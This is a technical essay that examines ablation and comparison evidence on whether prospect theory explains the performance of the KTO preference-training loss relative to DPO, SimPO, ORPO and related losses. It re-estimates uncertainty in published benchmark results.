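# Ablation evidence on whether prospect theory explains the performance of KTO and related preference losses

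## The prospect-theoretic explanation and what an ablation can show

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training language models on answers labeled good or bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived its loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat the standard method of the time, which needs richer data. They suggested that loss functions of this kind work partly because "they reflect human biases in decision-making".

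Later papers have repeated that explanation. *SLIME* (2026), which is about a different preference loss, still introduces KTO as "grounded in prospect theory", and *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, describes the loss as "consistent with human-aware calibration". The evidence on whether the explanation is right comes mostly from ablations, experiments that remove or change one component of a method and measure the effect. Most of these ablations date from 2024.

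### Preference training and the implied reward

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers to instructions. Because SFT provides only answers to imitate, developers usually add preference training, which also uses information about which answers are worse. The data for this stage are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, where an annotator prefers one answer, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$.

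Preference training involves two copies of the model. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the copy in training. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, normally the model as SFT left it. Comparing the two gives the implied reward of an answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The implied reward is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is 0.69 nats if training has doubled an answer's probability and −0.69 nats if training has halved it.

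To see why anyone would call this a reward, it helps to start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older recipe. RLHF assumes that a hidden reward $r^*$ lies behind the annotators' choices, and that they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Developers fit a separate model to this reward and train the policy to maximise it, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is simply the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs. This problem has an exact solution, a policy $\pi^*$ for which

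$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the log-ratio of the best policy recovers the hidden reward, up to a scale and a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. When two answers share a prompt, that term cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the cancellation to skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly:

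$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,y_w,y_l}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

DPO was the standard method that KTO set out to match. DPO's loss falls as the preferred answer's implied reward rises above that of the rejected answer. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so computing it requires both answers.

### The Kahneman-Tversky value function

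Prospect theory began in 1979 as an explanation of why people turn down gambles that would pay off on average. In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman gave people monetary gambles, asked what sure sum they would accept in place of each, and proposed a function for the subjective value of an outcome $z$. With $d = z - z_0$ for its distance from a reference point $z_0$, the function is

$$v = d^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

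The median parameters across their subjects were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, though individuals varied.

Three properties of the function matter here. People judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point $z_0$, such as what they already have, rather than by their resulting total (reference dependence). Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), which makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses. A loss weighs $\lambda$ times as much as an equal gain (loss aversion). With the median parameters, a gain of 100 dollars has a value of 57.5, a gain of 200 has a value of 105.9, and a loss of 100 has a value of −129.5. A person with these parameters would therefore refuse a coin toss that pays 200 dollars on heads and costs 100 on tails, although it pays 50 on average.

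In the full theory, people also misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this out, arguing that nobody sees a language model's full distribution of outputs.

### The KTO loss and the HALO family

KTO drops the pairs. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

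$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label, and the separate $\lambda_y$ term in front only keeps the loss from going negative. The loss is $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)))$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ for an undesirable one, which is how *SLIME* writes it. Training therefore raises the implied reward of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. The implied reward takes the place of money, and each of the three properties has an inexact counterpart in the formula.

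The reference point $z_0$ represents reference dependence. It is the policy's average drift from the reference model, so an answer counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than that average. Because sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Training treats this estimate as a constant when computing gradients.

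The logistic function represents diminishing sensitivity in KTO. It replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable, and keeps the S shape, concave above $z_0$ and convex below. But sensitivity diminishes much faster than in the human function. In the human function, moving from 10 units above the reference point to 100 lowers sensitivity to a further unit by about a quarter. In KTO at its default $\beta$ of 0.1, the same move, measured in nats, lowers it by more than 99.9%. Unlike the human function, the logistic function saturates, and $\beta$ determines how soon.

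The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ stand for loss aversion. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to outcomes below the reference point, whereas in KTO the weight depends on the answer's label, regardless of its implied reward. The two would coincide if training ended with every desirable answer above $z_0$ and every undesirable one below, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that they can differ before then. Both weights are 1 by default, which the authors call loss-neutral. The standard form of KTO, which produced most of its headline results, therefore gives losses no extra weight.

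KTO belongs to a wider family that its authors call human-aware losses, or HALOs. (The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, and a footnote disclaims any suggestion that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour.) The definition allows the implied reward a scaling factor $l(y)$, so that $r_\theta = l(y)\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and takes the reference point to be the expected reward over some distribution $Q$ of comparison answers. A loss $f$ is a HALO if, for some value function $v$ that never decreases and is concave for gains,

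$$f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[a_{x,y}\, v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Q[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\right] + C$$

where each $a_{x,y}$ is +1 or −1 and $C$ depends only on the data. DPO qualifies: put all of $Q$ on the rejected answer and let $v$ be $\log\sigma$.

This loose definition requires only a reference point and concavity in gains. Loss aversion is optional, as is the convexity in losses that gives the typical human curve its S shape, because Kahneman and Tversky found that a minority of people avoid risk in both gains and losses. A loss can therefore lack both features of the median human value function and still count as "human-aware". DPO's value function, for example, is concave everywhere and so lacks the S shape. Even if HALOs perform well, that would not by itself show that the median human value function is a good guide to designing losses.

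### Three claims inside the explanation

The statement that these losses work because they reflect human biases contains at least three separate claims:

- A component of the loss, such as the reference point, improves performance.
- The improvement goes in the direction that human data predict. An S-shaped value function should do better than one that is concave everywhere or straight, and undesirable answers should deserve roughly 2.25 times the weight of desirable ones.
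- The component helps because it matches how people judge answers.

An ablation tests directly whether a component helps. If the experimenter also varies the component, such as by running several class weights, the results can show whether the best setting lies on the side implied by human data. It is much harder to show that a component helps because it resembles human valuation, since removing a component removes all of its effects. If the logistic function is replaced with a straight line, the loss no longer resembles a human value function. It also no longer reduces the updates from examples that the policy has already learned or that contradict everything else it has learned. If performance drops, either change could be responsible.

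Ablations can still provide indirect evidence. If, across datasets and models, each component helped and the best curvature and loss weight both landed near the human medians, a common cause would start to look more likely than a separate coincidence for each component. The opposite pattern would count against the psychological account, especially if the best settings varied with some property of the data, such as the ratio of good to bad examples.

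A direct test would need a different experiment, in which researchers measure how annotators value text, fit a loss to the measurements, and compare it with an equally smooth and equally bounded loss that does not match anyone's valuations. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave the search for such value functions to future work, and they concede that a function fitted to monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". I think this concession is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of their conclusion.

 

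Their own theoretical analysis already contains an explanation that does without psychology. They prove that the KTO update shrinks to nothing as an example's implied reward goes to plus or minus infinity, and argue that this protects the model from mislabelled data. That argument would hold just as well if people valued gains and losses in a straight line. Several such plainer explanations compete with the prospect-theoretic one:

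- Unpaired data: KTO scores every answer separately, so it can learn from feedback that has no matching partner, and it is free to combine good and bad answers to different prompts in one batch.
- Class balancing: the class weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, as weights do in any classifier.
- Noise robustness: a saturating loss gives little gradient to examples that the policy strongly contradicts, and in noisy data many of those carry the wrong label.
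- Step size: $\beta$, the class weights and the slope of the value function all multiply the gradient, so changing any of them can change how far an update moves the model.
- Implicit regularisation: the reference point and the saturation limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model, which may preserve abilities that it already had.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a standard implementation, gives two of these readings. It says the loss weights good and bad examples asymmetrically "to reflect human loss aversion", and later says the same weights are meant to counter an imbalance in the number of examples. It also warns that each value of $\beta$ has a maximum learning rate, and that a lower $\beta$ calls for a lower rate. An ablation that varies $\beta$ at a fixed learning rate therefore cannot separate the effect of risk aversion from that of step size.

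### The main ablation table

Most of the argument about KTO's components goes back to one set of training runs. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model derived from Mistral 7B, and trained it for one pass (epoch) through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with synthetic labels. They used the preference pairs for DPO and the same answers individually for KTO, marking each preferred answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They also trained models using versions of KTO with a component removed or changed.

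The authors scored every model on six benchmarks, sampling at temperature 0.7. MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, GSM8K of grade-school maths problems, HumanEval of short Python programming tasks, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) of reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA of questions in many languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, prefers an answer to a baseline answer. The scores for TyDiQA and AlpacaEval 2 are in the appendix, and the other four are in the main text.

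| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| TyDiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 |

KTO's lead over DPO varies widely by benchmark. KTO scores 13.5 points higher on GSM8K, 8.5 higher on BBH and 4.7 higher on AlpacaEval 2, about the same on MMLU and HumanEval, and 5.3 lower on TyDiQA. GSM8K alone accounts for about 60% of the difference between the two averages.

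This experiment involves no human participants. The labels are synthetic, five of the benchmarks compare answers with a fixed key or run the code, and a language model judges the sixth. Models trained on human text and feedback may inherit human biases, but that needs its own evidence. If the psychological explanation were right, it would be odd for the largest gain to come on arithmetic problems with one right answer. Elsewhere, the paper reports a human evaluation of complete KTO and DPO models, but not of the ablated versions.

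The table also has no repeated runs with different random seeds and no confidence intervals, so readers have to estimate the uncertainty themselves. They can start by inferring the number of test questions from the GSM8K scores. All fifteen GSM8K scores in the paper's main text are multiples of 0.5. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, a score rounded to one decimal would end in 0 or 5 only about one time in five, and the chance of all fifteen doing so would be roughly 3 in 100 billion. A test of 200 questions would always produce multiples of 0.5, because each question would be worth half a point.

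The KTO paper does not mention a subset, but it is fairly safe to infer that its GSM8K scores came from 200 questions. Niklas Muennighoff and Douwe Kiela, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), which uses the same benchmarks with the same numbers of worked examples in the prompt, apart from an earlier version of AlpacaEval. Its GSM8K scores also move in steps of 0.5. That paper follows "largely the same evaluation setup" as Tülu 2, a family of open chat models. The Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), describes chain-of-thought testing on GSM8K, and its predecessor, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), used a random sample of 200 of the 1,319 questions to save time. The current public KTO code cannot confirm the subset. According to the notes in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a copy of the repository under Muennighoff's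 account, the developers have revised the code heavily since the paper, and it now runs a different evaluation package.

On that reading DPO solved 80 problems and KTO 107. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.535 \times 0.465}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points. The gap of 13.5 points is 2.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 23. KTO's advantage on GSM8K is probably real in this pair of models, but its size is very uncertain.

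The calculation matters more for the ablated versions, which score 4 to 11.5 points below full KTO on GSM8K. A 4-point deficit is eight questions, less than one standard error. A deficit would need to be about 10 points to be clearly more than luck in the choice of questions.

If every model answered the same 200 questions, a paired comparison would be more precise, because questions that both models solve or both fail drop out. If DPO and KTO disagreed on 60 of the 200, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3.8 points, and if they disagreed on only 40, it would be 3. Calculating the paired error requires results for each question, which the table does not give. If the subset inference is wrong and the evaluation used all 1,319 questions, the independent-sample error is only 1.9 points, and even a deficit of 4 points would be about two standard errors.

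None of these figures includes variation between training runs. Two runs of the same loss with different seeds can produce different models, and a single run of each loss cannot show how much they vary. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, which applied KTO to two of its own models, gives some reason for caution about the GSM8K gain in particular. The larger model rose from 61.5 to 79.5 on GSM8K but fell from 58.2 to 31.4 on TyDiQA, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 on GSM8K both before and after KTO.

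## Comparisons between whole losses, and what else differs between them

Ethayarajh and colleagues first asked whether losses that meet the HALO definition train better models than losses that do not, and compared two of each. The HALOs were DPO and a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The non-HALOs were conditional SFT (CSFT) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC).

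CSFT puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each answer, trains the model to reproduce both kinds, and supplies the "good" marker when the model is used. SLiC combines the SFT loss with a penalty that applies until the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a set margin. Normally in PPO, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. The simplified version worked offline, on the fixed answers in the dataset, with a dummy reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one.

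The experiment used four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), all trained on the same mixture of three preference datasets. All methods used the same settings except for method-specific hyperparameters. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT targets, the answers SFT would have used for the same prompts. Many of these targets are human-written, so a 50% win rate is hard to reach.

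The HALOs matched or beat the non-HALOs at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Since the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, the significant results come from two models, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so there was little difference to detect. Even with dummy rewards, offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, but it was unstable and sensitive to its hyperparameters.

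With only two losses on each side, many other differences could explain the gap. DPO and offline PPO both compare the policy with a frozen reference model, and the PPO version also had an explicit KL penalty. CSFT makes no such comparison, and it trains the model to write bad answers as well as good ones. The SLiC runs departed from the original method by using the SFT data instead of samples from the reference model, which were too slow to generate. The gap could therefore reflect regularisation toward the reference model or weaker baselines.

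### How DPO and PPO-Clip fit the definition

DPO fits this construction exactly with the scaling factor $l(y)$ set to $\beta$ and every $a_{x,y}$ set to −1. The rejected answer serves as the reference point for the preferred answer, so it has no value of its own here.

PPO-Clip, the standard form of PPO, takes more work. It operates on single tokens. Let $q$ be the ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference model's, and let the advantage $A$ be how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. The loss is

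$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

where the clip function holds $q$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. A good token stops earning credit once its probability has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, which makes the curve flat, and so concave, for large gains.

To find a reference point, Ethayarajh and colleagues split the advantage into $A = U - \bar{U}$, where $U$ is the expected future reward after the token and $\bar{U}$ is its average over the policy's choices. They treat $qU$ as the implied reward and the policy as the comparison distribution. Because $qU$ is not a log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, they assume another, "implied" pair of distributions whose log-ratio equals $qU$.

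The proof has two gaps. First, it assumes that $U$ is never negative, which makes every ratio between the implied distributions at least 1. Since each distribution must sum to 1, this is possible only if they are identical. Second, $qA = qU - q\bar{U}$, so the quantity subtracted from the reward is $q\bar{U}$, which changes with the token, but a HALO must have one reference point for each input.

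Ethayarajh and colleagues exclude CSFT and SLiC for that reason. Both losses depend on $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which equals the implied reward plus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Writing $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward minus a reference point would require a different reference point for every answer, unless the reference model gave all answers the same probability.

Read literally, though, the definition may admit even SFT. Let the value function be a straight line, $v(z) = z$, which never decreases and counts as concave. With a reference point of zero and every $a_{x,y}$ equal to −1, the HALO formula is

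$$-\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] + C = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + C$$

The first term on the right is the SFT loss. The second is constant during training, so $C$ can cancel it if $C$ is allowed to depend on the frozen reference model as well as the data. The reference point can also be zero, because the average implied reward is never negative over the policy's own outputs and never positive over the reference model's, so some mixture of the two sets of outputs has an average of zero. CSFT is SFT with markers, so it would qualify in the same way.

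The KTO paper attributes part of DPO's advantage over cross-entropy training, such as SFT, to DPO's membership in the family of human-aware losses (HALOs). Membership cannot explain that advantage if SFT is also a HALO. A stricter definition could exclude SFT by requiring the value function to be nonlinear somewhere in the region of gains. This would leave the narrower claim that it helps to stop updating on examples the model has already learned, which is plausible but does not depend on the value function resembling a human one. Being a HALO also does not ensure good performance. KTO with a linear value function still meets the original definition, but it scored 6.1 on BBH, compared with 46.3 for the SFT model it started from.

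### KTO against DPO at different sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues then ran KTO on the same seven models. When SFT came first, KTO and DPO were about equally good from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO had a higher win rate than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The difference on Pythia was not significant. "Matches or exceeds DPO" is a fair summary, but KTO clearly exceeded DPO only when they skipped SFT.

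The paper's human evaluation used Mistral 7B models trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of assistant conversations. Annotators saw a model's answer beside the SFT target and picked the better one. After the researchers dropped questions that needed specialist knowledge, 214 comparisons remained for each model. KTO won 72.9% and DPO won 62.1%. The 10.8-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

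So people probably did prefer the KTO model's answers. This is the most relevant human evidence in the paper, but it doesn't show which property of KTO led to that preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that one of their theorems helps explain why KTO's margin was larger with human judges. According to the theorem, two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences between answers and the same best policy, but different distributions of human value. A loss that fits preferences therefore doesn't necessarily maximise value.

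The theorem seems unable to explain why the human margin is larger than GPT-4's, because two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same text, and annotators see only text. The difference may also be due to chance, since it is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.5 if the samples are independent.

### Learning rate, prior SFT and response length

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that a model's performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other hyperparameter, and that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. They recommend starting KTO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but in their own comparisons they ran every method at DPO's default of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, to stay comparable with the original DPO work. If anything, this handicapped KTO, so it is no reason to dismiss KTO's wins. But some of the differences in behaviour may arise because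 DPO ran near its best learning rate and KTO ran well below its own.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) showed that changing the learning rate alone can greatly affect results. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the SimPO loss, doubling the rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 44.6% to 53.7% but cut the score on grade-school maths (GSM8K) from 77.0 to 57.4. That drop of nearly 20 points is larger than the gap between KTO and DPO on GSM8K in the KTO paper. The effect depends on the model. On Gemma-2-9B, rates between $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ made almost no difference to maths scores.

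A loss that changes the model less will tend to preserve its maths ability. This cannot fully explain the KTO paper's result, because KTO raised the SFT model's GSM8K score by 14.5 points.

KTO also makes twice as many updates as DPO in one pass through the same data, because the experiments used batches of 32 examples and KTO counts each answer as an example, while DPO counts each pair. Training KTO on only one answer per prompt removes this difference, and that version still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for DPO.

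Llama-13B and Llama-30B did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, which was not true of any other method in the comparison. Without SFT, DPO made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly the same. GPT-4 was judging conciseness along with helpfulness and harmlessness, so KTO's clearest wins came in a setting where DPO had an obvious and heavily penalised fault. Nobody has shown which part of KTO prevents that fault. The saturating value function could prevent it, but so could a learning rate too low to change the model much.

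Skipping SFT can hurt performance with KTO too. At the settings that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for newer models, Llama-3 8B scored about 65 on BBH with or without SFT, but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 32.4 with SFT and 20.4 without it.

### Comparisons by other groups

Meng and colleagues compared nine losses on four starting models and tuned each loss separately. In the two Base settings, they ran SFT on a pretrained model and then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two Instruct settings, they took a finished chat model and built preference pairs from its own answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. SimPO is the loss the paper introduced.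 Neither ORPO nor SimPO uses a reference model.

| Starting model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 44.7 |
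| Mistral-Base | GSM8K | 28.13 | 21.76 | 38.51 | 42.15 | 22.21 |
| Mistral-Instruct | GSM8K | 40.49 | 40.33 | 38.82 | 36.85 | 35.25 |
| Llama-3-Base | GSM8K | 46.32 | 38.67 | 38.97 | 50.04 | 31.54 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | GSM8K | 68.69 | 49.81 | 57.01 | 64.59 | 50.72 |

KTO loses its advantage on open-ended chat, scoring 2.0 to 7.2 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 across all four settings. Each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the two Mistral gaps could be due to chance, but the two Llama gaps probably are not. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, KTO scores below DPO in three settings and slightly above it in the fourth.

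KTO's maths advantage over DPO replicates with some starting models but not others. With Mistral-Base, which is close to the KTO paper's main setup, KTO beats DPO on GSM8K by 16.8 points, compared with 13.5 in the KTO paper. The scores are consistent with a test on all 1,319 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the lead. This makes the original finding more credible for that setup. With the other three starting models, KTO's lead is −1.5, 0.3 and 7.2 points.

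The test may have been unfair to KTO. Its learning-rate search went no higher than $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that KTO's developers recommend, and the test used the Adam optimizer, whereas the original comparisons used RMSProp. Niklas Muennighoff, a co-author of the KTO paper, advised on the KTO runs, but KTO might well have done better on chat at a higher learning rate.

On Llama-3-Instruct, KTO's scores look very much like those of a loss that changed the model less than DPO did. KTO scores between the starting model and DPO on both benchmarks, improving chat less and damaging maths less. The pattern was the same when Meng and colleagues relabelled the data with a stronger reward model. KTO scored 34.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 66.41 on GSM8K, while DPO scored 48.2 and 54.51. Mistral-Base does not fit this account, because KTO raised GSM8K well above the SFT score there, while DPO lowered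 it.

Other ways of restraining the model also preserve maths performance. ORPO beats KTO on GSM8K in three of the four settings, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its SFT term. When they added an SFT term to SimPO on the relabelled data, its GSM8K score rose from 55.65 to 64.06 and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4. The SFT term therefore produces much the same trade-off as KTO does relative to DPO, without modelling human biases.

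However, these rankings depend heavily on the setup. In the KTO paper, ORPO scored 17 points below KTO on GSM8K, whereas on Mistral-Base in the later comparison it scored 3.6 points above KTO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks KTO below the new loss it proposes on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, but people who propose a loss usually report that it wins, so this result adds little evidence.

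### Losses without a reference model

SimPO and ORPO offer a test of the family explanation that the KTO paper's first experiment could not. They have no reference model, so on the usual reading they are not HALOs, and they are more competitive than CSFT or SLiC. SimPO replaces the implied reward with the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

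Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. In the table, SimPO has the highest chat score in every setting.

Because its inventors ran that comparison, a more neutral one is useful. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses after the same SFT stage, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They moved ORPO's SFT term into that stage and gave its remaining term its own $\beta$. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, SimPO and ORPO did about as well as DPO or better. Whether a loss used a reference model made no consistent difference. The 2026 preprint on *SLIME*, another loss without a reference model, reports better results than DPO and SimPO. That evidence is weaker because all three losses ran at one learning rate, and SimPO's margin was below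 the range that Meng and colleagues had searched.

A defender of the HALO account could reply that SimPO is a HALO if the reference model gives every possible token the same probability. The reference model then adds only a constant to the average log-probability, which cancels between the two answers. With $l(y) = \beta/|y|$, $v(z) = \log\sigma(z - \gamma)$ and the rejected answer as the reference point, SimPO fits the definition exactly. But allowing a uniform reference model also makes SLiC's margin penalty a HALO, which means the original experiment was wrong to count it as a non-HALO. The experiment's grouping is correct only if uniform reference models are excluded, in which case non-HALOs do as well as HALOs.

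Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is harder to reclassify. It does use a reference model, and its loss is $(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - 1/(2\beta))^2$. This loss rises once the gap between the answers passes $1/(2\beta)$, so the natural value function eventually falls, which violates the definition. IPO still had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of the eight losses on Mistral 7B.

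Performance did differ between losses that compare answers and losses that don't. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that each depends on the difference between the scores of a preferred answer and the rejected answer paired with it. The other four losses are pointwise and score each answer separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, models trained with pairwise losses won 19.0% to 21.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, and those trained with pointwise losses won 13.5% to 17.3%. If four of the eight losses were picked at random, they would be the top four with probability 1/70 ($p = 0.014$). The Mistral results divide in the same way. On Llama 3.2 3B the differences were mixed, and on an easy summarisation task models trained with nearly every loss won more than 90% of comparisons.

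Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but one of their pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is nearly the same thing:

$$L_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is, up to a constant, KTO with equal class weights and a reference point fixed at zero, applied to pairs. It keeps the S-shaped value function that DPO lacks, but it performed worse than every pairwise loss on the two larger models. In maths training with Qwen 2.5 models, the pairwise losses again matched or beat the pointwise ones. KTO's moving reference point might close the gap, but the comparison gives no evidence that the S shape helps when pairs are available.

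They attribute the gap to differences between prompts in how high answers score on average. A pairwise loss is unaffected by this average because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss keeps pushing preferred answers up and rejected answers down even when the model already ranks them correctly, which uses some of the model's capacity to change the average. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss gets far, which would explain why the gap appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If this is right, scoring answers one at a time hurts KTO on paired data but should help it when the answers are unpaired.

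## Unpaired data and the match between good and bad prompts

Ethayarajh and colleagues got KTO's main results by training on preference pairs split into single answers. The data still contained both a good and a bad answer to each prompt, so KTO might have benefited from the pairs without using them explicitly. To test this, they kept only one answer per prompt, either the good one or the bad one.

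On UltraFeedback, the one-answer version kept nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO, which was trained on twice as many answers. It scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BBH, and its average over the six benchmarks was 39.7, only 0.2 below full KTO. It also scored 37.7 on TyDiQA, where full KTO did poorly with 31.2. If the GSM8K test had 200 questions, the one-answer version's 10-point lead over DPO there is about two standard errors.

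OpenAssistant provides a more natural test, because none of its answers depends on the other answers to the same prompt. Keeping one answer per prompt cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT targets:

| Model | Win rate (%), with 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no further training | 52.5 ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
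| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 |
| Official Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.1 ± 3.1 |

One-answer KTO appears to have done about as well as DPO with much less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that it outperforms DPO, but the gap is 3.1 points, which is about one standard error if the samples are independent.

These runs show that KTO doesn't need hidden pairs. But the labels still came from comparisons, so a "good" answer was one that had been preferred to another answer to the same prompt. Neither experiment included another loss that learns from single good and bad answers, so neither can show whether prospect theory helped.

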